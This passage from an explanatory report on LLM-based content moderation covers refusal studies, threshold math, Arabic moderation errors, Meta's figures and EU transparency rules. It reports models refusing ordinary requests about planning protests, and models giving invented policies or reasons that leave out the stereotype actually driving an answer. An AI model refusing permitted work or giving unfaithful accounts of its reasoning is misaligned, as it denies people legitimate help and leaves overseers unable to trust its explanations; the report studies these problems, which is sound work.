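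The Board says it cannot determine the cause. The training text, later adjustments and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Taiwan complicates any explanation based on law alone, because it protects political speech well, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Changing the name of a country also brings in everything else the model has learned about that country. Protesters in Thailand or Saudi Arabia face real danger, and a model might be responding to that. When models advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive ones. But a model's stated reason may not be the real one, and caution about danger in Thailand does little to help someone planning a demonstration in Brisbane.

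The main result also rests on a small sample of two prompts and ten jurisdictions. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal are 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions, but the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be much larger or smaller with other wordings or countries.

In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) argues that the findings deserve serious attention and cites the 45% refusal rate for China. Calvert contrasts the study with a policy the US Federal Trade Commission proposed the same month, which targets AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. The Board had data, while all but one of the Commission's examples were hypothetical. In *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, Bell (2026) notes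 that the Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. The Board has an interest in being needed elsewhere, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. However, the Board says Meta had no part in the research, and Meta's own model was among those with a large gap.

The study does not show that these models would remove a flyer that someone else wrote. A platform could test this by having its own moderation model judge the flyers Grok 4 Fast produced under the published rule.

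Counting refusals can also miss milder forms of moderation. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 200 books that people had tried to restrict in US schools and libraries, and 200 with no record of such challenges. The models refused only 30 times in 40,800 replies, or 0.07%. But they used warning language, such as "mature content", in 44.6% of replies about the challenged books and 33.3% of replies about the others.

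Some of that difference is justified, because the challenged books contain far more sexual content. The counting method also exaggerates it. The largest gap, 19 percentage points, appeared when the researchers asked why the book had been challenged. A truthful answer often has to mention explicit content, which their keyword search then counts as a warning. When they asked only for a plot summary, the gap was less than three points. On a platform, the equivalent is a warning screen or a lower place in people's feeds, so a test that records only removals could miss unequal treatment.

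How often a model evades a question can also depend on the language. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent sensitive queries in 13 languages to 15 models from 12 locations. Replies were evasive or partial 14.3% of the time in German and 24.9% of the time in Zulu. The models are older, and some may have been evasive in Zulu because they understood it poorly. Whatever the cause, testing only in English would not have revealed the difference.

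### Changes that nobody announces

A company can change a hosted model without telling the businesses that use it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting such changes. The system uses fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics. About every two weeks, it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page and records whether they refuse. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation tool every week. Because the text stays the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the model or the software around it.

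Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but they varied widely by topic. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on subjects sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Refusals by OpenAI's models also changed over time without any announcement from the company. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion that it had previously repeated, and GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards.

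Dai and colleagues note that Texas was passing a bill against abortion medication that week, but they have no evidence of a connection. The jumps also involve only a few pages, since each topic started with ten. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, even after the researchers had shortened it, so its overall refusal rate may partly reflect a tendency to refuse long passages.

To rule out chance, the researchers ran several pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the control, an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed in the regular tests. A single run would miss a refusal that frequent one time in four, so a platform needs to repeat its tests before concluding that a model has changed or stayed the same.

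### A test before launch and after every update

These studies measure models in general, and a platform needs to know how its own system applies its own rule. Before testing, the policy staff should write down which changes to a post ought to affect the verdict. Otherwise they may be tempted to excuse whatever differences they find. Under the draft hate speech rule, the expected verdicts on the woman's screenshot and on the man's message, if he posts it himself, would be:

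| Change | The woman's screenshot | The man's own post |
|---|---|---|
| None | ALLOWED | VIOLATES |
| A slur for a different ethnic group | ALLOWED | VIOLATES |
| An insult for a party's supporters instead of the slur | ALLOWED | ALLOWED |
| The same text in another language | ALLOWED | VIOLATES |
| The man is a government minister | ALLOWED | VIOLATES |
| No caption | REVIEW | Does not apply |

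Staff then collect several hundred real posts that people have already labelled, and make versions of each that differ in one feature. Templates like those of Fasching and Lelkes can cover more groups with little work, but real posts should make up much of the set. People who know the language and the groups have to check every version, because slurs differ in severity and a swapped name can make a sentence absurd. Staff should drop any pair that is not equivalent.

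Staff should test the complete system, with the same prompt, image reader and thresholds that users will face. Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek gave evasive replies more often when they ran it on their own computers than when they used the company's service, so results from one setup may not hold for another. Staff should run each post several times and record both the score and the final action, including warning screens and referrals to a reviewer.

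The next step is to count the pairs in which the system removes only one version. Suppose there are 500 pairs that differ only in the ethnic group. The system removes only the version about group A in 40 pairs and only the version about group B in 15. The difference in removal rates is

(40 − 15)/500 = 5 percentage points.

The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move that figure, is roughly √(40 + 15)/500, or 1.5 points. The 5-point difference is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the platform compares 125 groups, however, about six will show a significant difference at the usual 5% level even if the system treats them all alike. Staff should retest those groups with new posts before changing anything.

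The platform should decide in advance how large a gap it will tolerate, and give a named person the authority to stop the launch if the gap is larger. To reduce a gap, staff can clarify the rule, choose another model or send the affected kind of post to human reviewers. Then they should rerun the whole test, because a sentence added to protect one group can change the verdicts on another. The rerun should include pairs that the people making the repair have not seen.

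A system that removes every screenshot containing a slur would pass this comparison and still fail the woman, so the platform also has to check the verdicts against the table.

After every change to the model, prompt or thresholds, the platform should run the same set of posts through the system again and compare the old and new verdicts post by post. If it rents the model, it should also run the test every week or two, even when it has changed nothing itself. When verdicts shift, staff can rerun the affected posts 100 times alongside unrelated control posts, as Dai and colleagues did. If the shift is real and breaks the rule, the platform can return to the previous version. A supplier may already have withdrawn that version, so the platform needs enough reviewers to take over the affected posts until it has a replacement.

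## Setting the point at which a post is removed

With a classifier, the result of a swapped-name test depends partly on the threshold for removing a post. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also removes more innocent posts. Unless the model is perfect, whoever sets the threshold at the platform has to decide how many wrongful removals to accept to prevent one missed abusive post.

### Two costs and a formula

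Suppose the score for the woman's screenshot is the probability *p* that it breaks the hate speech rule. Let *w* be the cost of a wrongful removal and *m* the cost of a miss, and assume that a correct decision costs nothing. If the platform removes the post, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*w*. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is *pm*. Removal has the lower expected cost when

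(1 − *p*)*w* < *pm*, or, rearranged, *p* > *w*/(*w* + *m*).

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, it is 0.2. The woman's post, with a score of 0.6, stays up under the first threshold and comes down under the second, even though the rule and the model are the same.

Setting a threshold requires a moral judgment about how bad a wrongful removal (*w*) is compared with a miss (*m*). Engineers cannot measure either harm. A wrongful removal may silence a woman who has been abused, and a miss may leave a slur where the people it insults will see it. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, and a platform that has never discussed it still has one, because a threshold *t* implies that *w*/*m* = *t*/(1 − *t*). At 0.95, one wrongful removal counts as much as 19 misses. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation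 tools have cut-offs of about 0.40 and 0.63. If their scores were true probabilities, which they may not be, OpenAI's default would imply that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful flag, and Mistral's that a wrongful flag is 1.7 times as bad as a miss.

The weights should differ between rules, since missing a credible threat is far worse than missing a rude joke. They can also change within a day. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action. The same suspension in a quiet week would have done the coalition little harm. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta blamed its network security software. That software is not a hate speech classifier, but timing matters in the same way for a removed post.

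Platforms can also send a post to a human reviewer, which takes staff time and delays the decision. Let *r* measure that burden. If the reviewer is always right, review is better than leaving the post up when *r* < *pm*, and better than removing it when *r* < (1 − *p*)*w*. With *w* = 4, *m* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, the platform should leave a post up when *p* is below 0.2, remove it automatically when *p* is above 0.95, and send it to a reviewer when *p* is in between. This is the reasoning behind the two-threshold hate speech classifiers that Kayyali described. The woman's post, at 0.6, would go to a reviewer.

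### When a score is a probability

The formula works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of posts with that score that break the rule. For example, 80% of posts that score 0.8 should be violations. A classifier can rank posts sensibly without being calibrated. To check calibration, the platform can have people label 1,000 posts that scored about 0.8. If only 500 break the rule, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the platform has to find the higher score at which 80% of posts are violations.

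A score can be calibrated overall and badly wrong for one language. Suppose 900 of those 1,000 posts are in English and 756 of them break the rule, while only 44 of the 100 Arabic posts do. The total is 800 violations in 1,000, as calibration requires, but the platform would be removing Arabic posts that probably don't break the rule. Arabic speakers would then get less protection from wrongful removal than the platform's own weights require, unless it used a higher cut-off for Arabic, even though that may look like special treatment.

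Calibration also depends on whose labels count as correct. A score that matches the majority's labels for messages like the man's will be too low by the standards of a jury with six members from the insulted group.

An LLM that answers only VIOLATES or ALLOWED gives no score. Staff can run the same post ten times and count the answers, but they can't treat eight VIOLATES answers as a probability of 0.8 until someone has checked such counts against labelled posts.

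### A billion posts

Suppose a platform receives a billion posts, of which one million (0.1%) break a rule. Its system catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts, so it flags 950,000 posts correctly and 9.99 million wrongly. Only about 9% of its flags are correct, because there are 999 posts that break no rule for every one that does.

Staff can raise the threshold, so that the system catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent posts. They can also add a second review before any removal. The table assumes that the second reviewer confirms 90% of the real violations and clears 95% of the innocent posts:

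| Arrangement | Violations removed | Innocent posts removed | Share of removals that are right | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 950,000 | 9,990,000 | 9% | 50,000 |
| Stricter threshold | 800,000 | 999,000 | 44% | 200,000 |
| Original threshold and second review | 855,000 | 499,500 | 63% | 145,000 |
| Stricter threshold and second review | 720,000 | 49,950 | 94% | 280,000 |

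The formula also applies to a whole batch of flagged posts. Removing the batch is better than leaving it all up only if the share of correct flags exceeds *w*/(*w* + *m*). If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, that share has to be above 80%, and only the last arrangement is better than no moderation. If a miss is four times as bad, 20% is enough, and only the first arrangement fails. The best choice then becomes the original threshold with a second review. If each wrongful removal counts as 1 and each miss as 4, its total harm is about 1.08 million, compared with 1.17 million for the stricter threshold with review.

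A threshold of 0.8 on a calibrated score could not produce the first row, because at least 80% of the posts above it would be violations. A calibrated score reflects how rare violations are, whereas the 95% and 1% figures do not. A manager who hears that a system is right about 99% of innocent posts may easily conclude that 99% of its flags are right.

Second review is expensive at the original threshold. Reading 10.94 million flagged posts would take about 2,400 people a month, at two minutes a post and 150 hours per person. The stricter threshold reduces this to about 400 people but adds 135,000 misses. An LLM could do the second review for much less money, but the table's figures depend on the second reviewer catching 95% of the classifier's wrongful flags. An LLM that has learned from the same labels as the classifier may repeat its mistakes, such as reacting to the slur in the woman's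 screenshot and ignoring the caption.

### The 77% figure for Arabic

Critics of automated moderation often cite a figure of 77% for Facebook's mistakes in Arabic. The figure comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress. News organisations published stories about the documents in October 2021. *The Facebook Papers* (2021), a notice from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, dates them to late 2020.

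Later accounts disagree about who made the mistakes. In 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation attributed them to algorithms that "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* also attributes the errors to algorithms, and places them in the Middle East and North Africa. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story by reporters who had access to the documents, attributes the 77% to human reviewers. Most of them were Moroccans working for contractors, and they flagged inoffensive posts in dialects they did not know well. Software and people may both have been involved, so the figure is not a reliable measure of an algorithm's error rate.

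The 77% figure is also ambiguous. It probably means that 77% of the posts flagged or deleted as terrorist content were innocent, so about 23% of those decisions were right. Read literally, it could mean that Facebook took down 77% of all inoffensive Arabic posts, but that would have left little Arabic on the site. Being right 23% of the time is dreadful for the people affected, though still better than the 9% in the billion-post example. In that example, 77% of flags would be wrong if the system flagged only about 0.3% of innocent posts. The figure therefore doesn't show that an ordinary Arabic post was likely to be removed, or how much terrorist content got through. The AP story does not state how many decisions the figure covers or over what period.

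### Unequal errors

The documents' other findings do not depend on that one number. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, reviewers wrongly flagged one set of posts in Egyptian Arabic 90% of the time. The Casablanca office had told Facebook that it could handle "every dialect", although speakers of some Arabic dialects cannot understand each other. Contractors in Ireland complained that they had to rely on Google Translate.

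The rule also encouraged wrongful removals. Mai el-Mahdy, who worked on Arabic moderation at Facebook until 2017, recalled that the company treated people who posted about militant activity without clearly condemning it as supporters. Under that rule, leaving up a violating post counts as a very serious error, and journalists who cover militants bear most of the consequences. In 2014, Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, lost an account with 200,000 followers and six years of photographs and memories. By 2021 he had started again 17 times.

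Slaieh had tried avoiding the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner" and putting symbols between the letters of militant groups' names. Other users got past Instagram's hate speech filters by writing in an old form of Arabic script without dots. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), found similar tactics among users in North Africa, who believed that platforms were censoring them for political reasons. These disguises make posts harder to classify, because innocent people start to write like people evading moderation of banned content. CDT also found that platforms had too little training data in North African dialects and used annotators who were not native speakers. A platform with those problems can't easily fix its calibration, because the labels it would use to check it are also poor.

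In the same period, Facebook missed a great deal of abuse. Iraq had the highest volume of reported hate speech in the region, but hardly any reviewers knew the Iraqi dialect. Facebook had no list of slurs used in Afghanistan from which to build filters in Dari and Pashto. In India, it left up much anti-Muslim content because it lacked moderators and filters in Hindi and Bengali.

Facebook's published statistics gave little sign of these misses. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* discusses a disclosure letter from Haugen that contrasts two numbers. Facebook boasted of finding over 90% of the hate speech it identified before anyone reported it, while internal records put the share of all hate speech that it removed as low as 3–5%. Both can be true, because the higher number leaves out the hate speech that stayed up. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and the platform removes 40, including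 37 before anyone complains, it has removed 4% of the hate speech but can report that it found 92.5% of its removals proactively.

Elswah (2024), in *Does AI Understand Arabic?*, uses the term "inconsistent moderation" for wrongly deleting some Arabic content while leaving up other content that breaks the rules. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because reducing one increases the other. Where both are common, the platform needs scores that better separate violations from innocent posts, which requires better labels, models and reviewers for that language.

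In 2021 the Oversight Board called for an independent review of how Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew. The consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) published its review for Meta in September 2022. BSR found that during the fighting of May 2021 Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR considered the bias unintentional, but the result for the people affected was much the same as if Meta had deliberately set a low threshold for Arabic and switched off automatic detection for Hebrew.

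In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab annotators whether 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted during the Palestine-Israel conflict broke its rules. Most annotators judged that they did not. The sample includes only deleted posts, so it cannot show what Facebook missed, and it may not be typical of all deletions. The annotators may also have sympathised with the posts. But Facebook's reviewers had their own biases and often understood the dialect less well, so there is no obvious reason to treat their verdicts as the correct ones.

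### Moderation services for sale

Smaller platforms often buy moderation from a large technology company, and the seller's default settings then include a choice between the two errors. In 2024 Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, in *Watching the Watchers*, tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on four collections of hateful and harmless texts. The table gives the error rates for one of these, MegaSpeech, with 50,000 short texts. The last two columns apply the two sets of moral weights to 100 harmless and 100 hateful texts:

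| Service | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Cost if a wrongful flag counts 4 and a miss 1 | Cost if a wrongful flag counts 1 and a miss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10.4% | 43.9% | 85.5 | 186.0 |
| Google | 41.3% | 12.0% | 177.2 | 89.3 |
| Microsoft | 16.9% | 41.9% | 109.5 | 184.5 |
| OpenAI | 8.4% | 37.3% | 70.9 | 157.6 |

Google's service has the highest weighted error under the first set of weights and the lowest under the second. Hartmann and colleagues rank it worst overall because it flags so much harmless text, though they could not entirely rule out a mistake in their setup. A forum for survivors of abuse might still prefer it.

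Half of the texts in each collection were toxic, so the balance of errors would be very different on a real platform. If one post in a thousand broke the rules, wrongful flags would far outnumber missed violations for all four services. Everyday posts are also easier to clear than test sentences about minorities, so the 41.3% is a poor guide to how Google's service would treat holiday photographs or recipes. All four companies may have changed their services since 2024.

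The services also made different errors for different groups. They tended to flag too much speech about people of colour and LGBTQ people, and most were unreliable at detecting hatred of Asian, Latin American and disabled people. When the researchers changed only the name of the group in a sentence, the toxicity score was higher for most minorities than for the majority group, but usually not by much. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ people and appeared in every service. Even a small increase can get a post removed if its score is already close to the threshold. If naming a minority adds 0.05 to the score, a harmless post that would have scored 0.77 scores 0.82 and is removed.

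Every service had trouble with hatred that avoids obvious insults. On ToxiGen, a collection of such texts, Google's service missed 35.5% of the hateful ones and Microsoft's missed 64%. The Polish post about curtains is hatred of this kind. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would also remove many posts by people who, like the woman, quote abuse to complain about it.

### Meta's figures

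Meta defends its changeover by comparing its new systems with people. It told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, as Wallace reports. In November 2026 it gave the Guardian the same figures as the average result of its "latest tests", according to Harrison Dupré. The Financial Times report dates from June, so either the tests were at least five months old or new ones had produced identical results.

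Both figures are relative to an error rate that Meta has not given. If human reviewers are wrong in 5% of cases, 13% fewer errors would lower the rate to 4.35%. If 77% of their flags are wrong, as in the leaked documents, it would lower the rate to 67%.

Meta also does not make clear which errors it counts as "mistakes". Suppose human reviewers judge a batch of posts that contains 100 violations. They catch 80, miss 20 and wrongly remove 20 innocent posts. A system that catches 10% more violations catches 88 and misses 12. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, these fall from 20 to about 17. If it means errors of both kinds, the total falls from 40 to about 35, but about 23 of those are wrongful removals, more than the human reviewers made. Meta's statement refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which suggests wrongful removals but could mean both.

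A system can also make fewer errors than people on average but more in some languages. If it makes 20% fewer errors in the languages that account for 90% of human errors, and 50% more in the rest, it makes 13% fewer overall. Meta has not published the figures by language, and employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English.

Meta reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI caught "over two times more" violating content than human reviewers did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. It does not state the baseline for the second figure, which could be those reviewers or Meta's earlier software. It also gives no sample size, languages or actual error rates, and a 60% reduction could be a fall from 5% to 2% or from 50% to 20%.

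Solicitation is probably relatively easy for software to detect, because people who sell sex online reuse the same phrases, emojis and links. Success there is weak evidence that the software can judge posts like the woman's. Meta also checks its models against its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment. If it used the same standard in these tests, a "mistake" means that the model disagreed with those reviewers, and the tests cannot detect any error that the reviewers and the model share.

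Meta does publish one figure for wrongful removals across its platforms. It estimates that it incorrectly removes less than 0.1% of the content people produce on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For every 100 billion pieces, that allows up to 100 million mistakes. Meta calls this measure "enforcement precision", but precision normally means the share of removals that are right, and Meta divides by all content instead. The stricter threshold in the billion-post example would also have an error rate below 0.1% by Meta's measure, with 999,000 wrongful removals, even though more than half of its removals are wrong. The number of removals alongside the number of mistakes would be a better guide. Successful appeals reveal some of those mistakes, but only the ones that users contest.

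The rate of mistakes stayed about the same in the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta calls "a very brief period". Meta does not say how long the period lasted or how many people the bug affected.

The enforcement reports also estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025, after Meta adjusted its detection software. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently without any real change in what people saw. Meta attributes the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

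In its latest report, for January to June 2026, Meta credits LLMs with the fall in nudity on Facebook. It had already announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so part of the fall could come from a new way of counting, as the rise on Instagram did. To separate this effect from a real fall, Meta could have people label one sample of posts from before the change and one from after it, under the same instructions and without seeing the AI's verdicts.

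## Telling people what was decided and why

Prevalence and error rates help the public judge a moderation system, but the woman cannot learn from them why her own screenshot came down. Companies and regulators use the word "transparency" for at least four different things, and a platform can do one of them well and neglect the rest:

| What the platform does | What a person can do with it | What it leaves out |
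|---|---|---|
| Publishes the rule | Decide what to post, or argue that the rule is bad | How the platform applied the rule to a given post |
| Notifies the person | Find out that the platform acted, and appeal in time | Whether the decision was right |
| Explains the decision | Dispute it, or change the post | Whether other people get the same treatment |
| Publishes totals | Compare platforms, languages and years | Every individual case |

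Notification matters most when the restriction is hard to see. A user will notice if their post vanishes, but if the platform only stops recommending it, they may think nobody was interested. The Oversight Board has criticised Meta for demoting posts without an explanation.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, covers all four. Article 14 of the text published by the Council of the EU deals with the rules. A service's terms must describe its restrictions and the tools it uses to moderate content, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The service must use plain language and inform users of any significant change to the terms. The article does not mention prompts, so it is unclear whether a platform that deleted clause 3 from its LLM's instructions would have to tell anyone.

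Article 17 deals with notices and explanations. A platform that removes or demotes a post, stops payments for it or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons, at the latest on the day the restriction starts. The statement has to include:

- the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts
- the facts the platform relied on, including whether somebody had reported the post
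- any use of automation, both in finding the post and in deciding what to do with it
- the law or the term that the post breaks, and why the platform thinks so
- the ways to challenge the decision.

The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and must allow the user to challenge the decision effectively. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out that the law sets no benchmark for this, so platforms decide how much detail is reasonable.

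Only the person whose content or account the platform restricts gets a statement of reasons. Suppose the woman instead reports the man's message as illegal, and the platform leaves it up. Article 16 requires the platform to tell her what it decided, whether it used software and how to contest the decision, but not to give her reasons at that point.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their moderation totals in a report at least once a year. The report must also describe the platform's automated tools and give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error. Under Article 24(5), platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission, without undue delay and without personal data. Small companies are exempt from the reports and the database, but they must still send statements of reasons to the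 users affected.

By 16 November 2026 the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements, according to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026). The database does not contain the posts themselves, so nobody can tell from a statement whether a removal was right. Researchers can still check whether the statements are informative and whether they agree with the platforms' reports.

### What the platforms disclose

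*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes that comparison for eight large platforms. It uses the 630 million statements submitted in the second half of 2025 and the first reports to follow the Commission's common template, which cover the same months.

Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. This means about 4 in 100 of its flags were wrong, and it missed nearly half of the violations. These figures are more useful than Meta's worldwide estimate, which gives wrongful removals as a share of all content.

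The accuracy figure is much less useful. It counts every harmless post the software correctly ignores, so almost any tool scores close to 100% when violations are rare. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%, which would mean its software found 15 of every 10,000 violations. If the figures all describe the same posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke a rule, and software that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. Trujillo and colleagues question how to interpret the recall figure, because YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements.

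Very large platforms also have to break these figures down by official EU language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Even a complete breakdown would leave out Arabic, the language of some of the worst known moderation errors, because it is not an official EU language.

TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, which fits its "AI-first" approach, but the entries on automation from X, Facebook and Instagram are hard to believe. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, yet it acted on nearly all of the content the day it appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, while their own reports described extensive automated moderation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025)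 had already described the same kind of contradiction at all three, so the common template did not fix it.

Differing definitions may explain part of this. If a reviewer adds an image to a matching bank and software then removes 10,000 copies, one company could call those removals fully automated and another partly automated. Whatever the cause, a user cannot rely on this field to tell whether a person looked at a post.

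The number of entries should also match the number of actions in the reports. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, it often did not:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
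| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

X submits statements only about illegal content, so if it removed the woman's screenshot under its own hate speech rule, the removal would probably never appear in the database. Some platforms also submit statements late. The median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X, though LinkedIn usually submitted its statements the same day. Users get a separate message, so none of this proves that the platforms failed to notify them. Trujillo and colleagues also cannot tell which of the two counts is more accurate.

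### Vague grounds

Kaushal and colleagues estimated in 2024 that more than 99.8% of the statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. This is expected, since most moderation enforces company rules. The problem is that the statements give so little detail. Ranucci and colleagues cite research that found nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

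They think the Commission's form is partly to blame. It offers 17 categories, including a catch-all for other violations of the provider's terms. The catch-all has subcategories for age restrictions and banned goods, which other categories also cover. Every breach of a platform's rules is a breach of its terms, so a company can always truthfully choose the catch-all. The fields that would add detail are optional, and platforms seldom fill them in.

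Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort the published rules of 31 services into the 17 categories. It chose the catch-all most often, in 21.4% of its assignments, although it faced no legal risk. But its choices often differed from those of the one person who checked a sample, so the overlap between the form's categories is better evidence. The researchers mainly propose a compulsory field for the kind of rule the platform enforced, because many rules, such as those on who may open an account, have nothing to do with harm.

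Requiring platforms to fill in a field does not ensure that they explain their decisions. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, and 18 contained no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had typed "VIDE", French for "empty", into the required field for the facts. Another listed possible reasons and seemed to choose the one that said the content was not in German, but it recorded the content's language as German. The most specific statement named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use, so its developer could act on it at once.

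The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked its grading. The notices users received may also have been better than the public entries. For instance, the database has no field for how to appeal, although the user's notice must include that information.

### Two notices for the same post

Suppose the model wrongly marks the woman's screenshot as a violation, despite the exception in clause 3. She could receive this notice:

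> We removed your post because it doesn't follow our rules. We have these rules to keep our community safe.

If she appeals, she has to guess what to argue against. A better notice would be:

> We removed your post of 2 December in every country, and it will stay down unless you win an appeal. We removed it under clause 1 of our hate speech rule, which bans slurs against protected groups. This version of the rule has been in force since 1 October. The fifth word of the message in your screenshot is a slur for an ethnic group. Clause 3 allows a slur in a screenshot of another person's message if you object to the message or report having received it. We decided that your caption, "This is what he sent me last night," does neither. We also checked your post against our bullying and privacy rules and found no violation. Software found the post, and a language model decided to remove it. No user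 reported it, and no person has reviewed it. You have six months to appeal, free of charge, with the button below, and we ask you to tell us which of these points is wrong. You can also go to an independent dispute body or to court.

The mistake is now obvious. Her caption does say she received the message, so clause 3 applies, and she can answer the notice in one sentence. A platform may not like exposing its errors this way, but the appeals it receives will be shorter and clearer.

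The detailed notice is not much harder to produce, because a template can fill in nearly all of it from the published rule, the post and the system's records.

If someone reported the post, the notice should say so, though the DSA allows the platform to name that person only where strictly necessary. The man who sent the abuse may well be the one who reported the post. Notices need particular care when the report came from a government, because the user may otherwise mistake a state's demand for a company's rule. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes more specific notices for posts that Meta removes after a government reports them as illegal. Over one year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, but these rates don't measure whether users understood the notices.

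### Why a model's reasons may not be the cause

An LLM could write the woman a warmer, more personal message than a template, perhaps saying that her caption was too brief to outweigh the harm of repeating the slur. But the company usually doesn't know whether the caption's length affected the verdict, and it would need to know that before sending the message.

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented material. The company did not directly train the reasoning to take any particular form, because it wants developers to be able to study how the model reaches a verdict. Training the reasoning to look right might make it tidier without making it true. But a platform that pasted the reasoning unedited into a notice could accuse the woman of breaking a rule that does not exist.

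In the Oversight Board's study of political refusals, some models also cited a policy against criticising named leaders that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. The Board concluded that the reasons LLMs give are "not a reliable explanation for their behavior". The study did not cover moderation verdicts, but a moderation model produces its reasons in the same way.

A reason left out of an explanation is harder to spot than an invented one. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models based answers on a stereotype and then justified them without mentioning it. A moderation model that is stricter about insults to one group than another could likewise cite clause 1 every time and never mention the group.

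Good writing doesn't show that an explanation is sound, either. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), people rated explanations of hate speech verdicts in English, French and Greek. They rated the content lower when the verdict was wrong, but the prose could still be fluent. Some explanations exaggerated how toxic the text was. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a reason can seem plausible to a reader without being why the system made the decision.

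There is evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics. Other models acted as the observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. If *a*₀ is the share of correct predictions without it and *a*₁ the share with it, the gain is

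*G* = (*a*₁ − *a*₀)/(1 − *a*₀).

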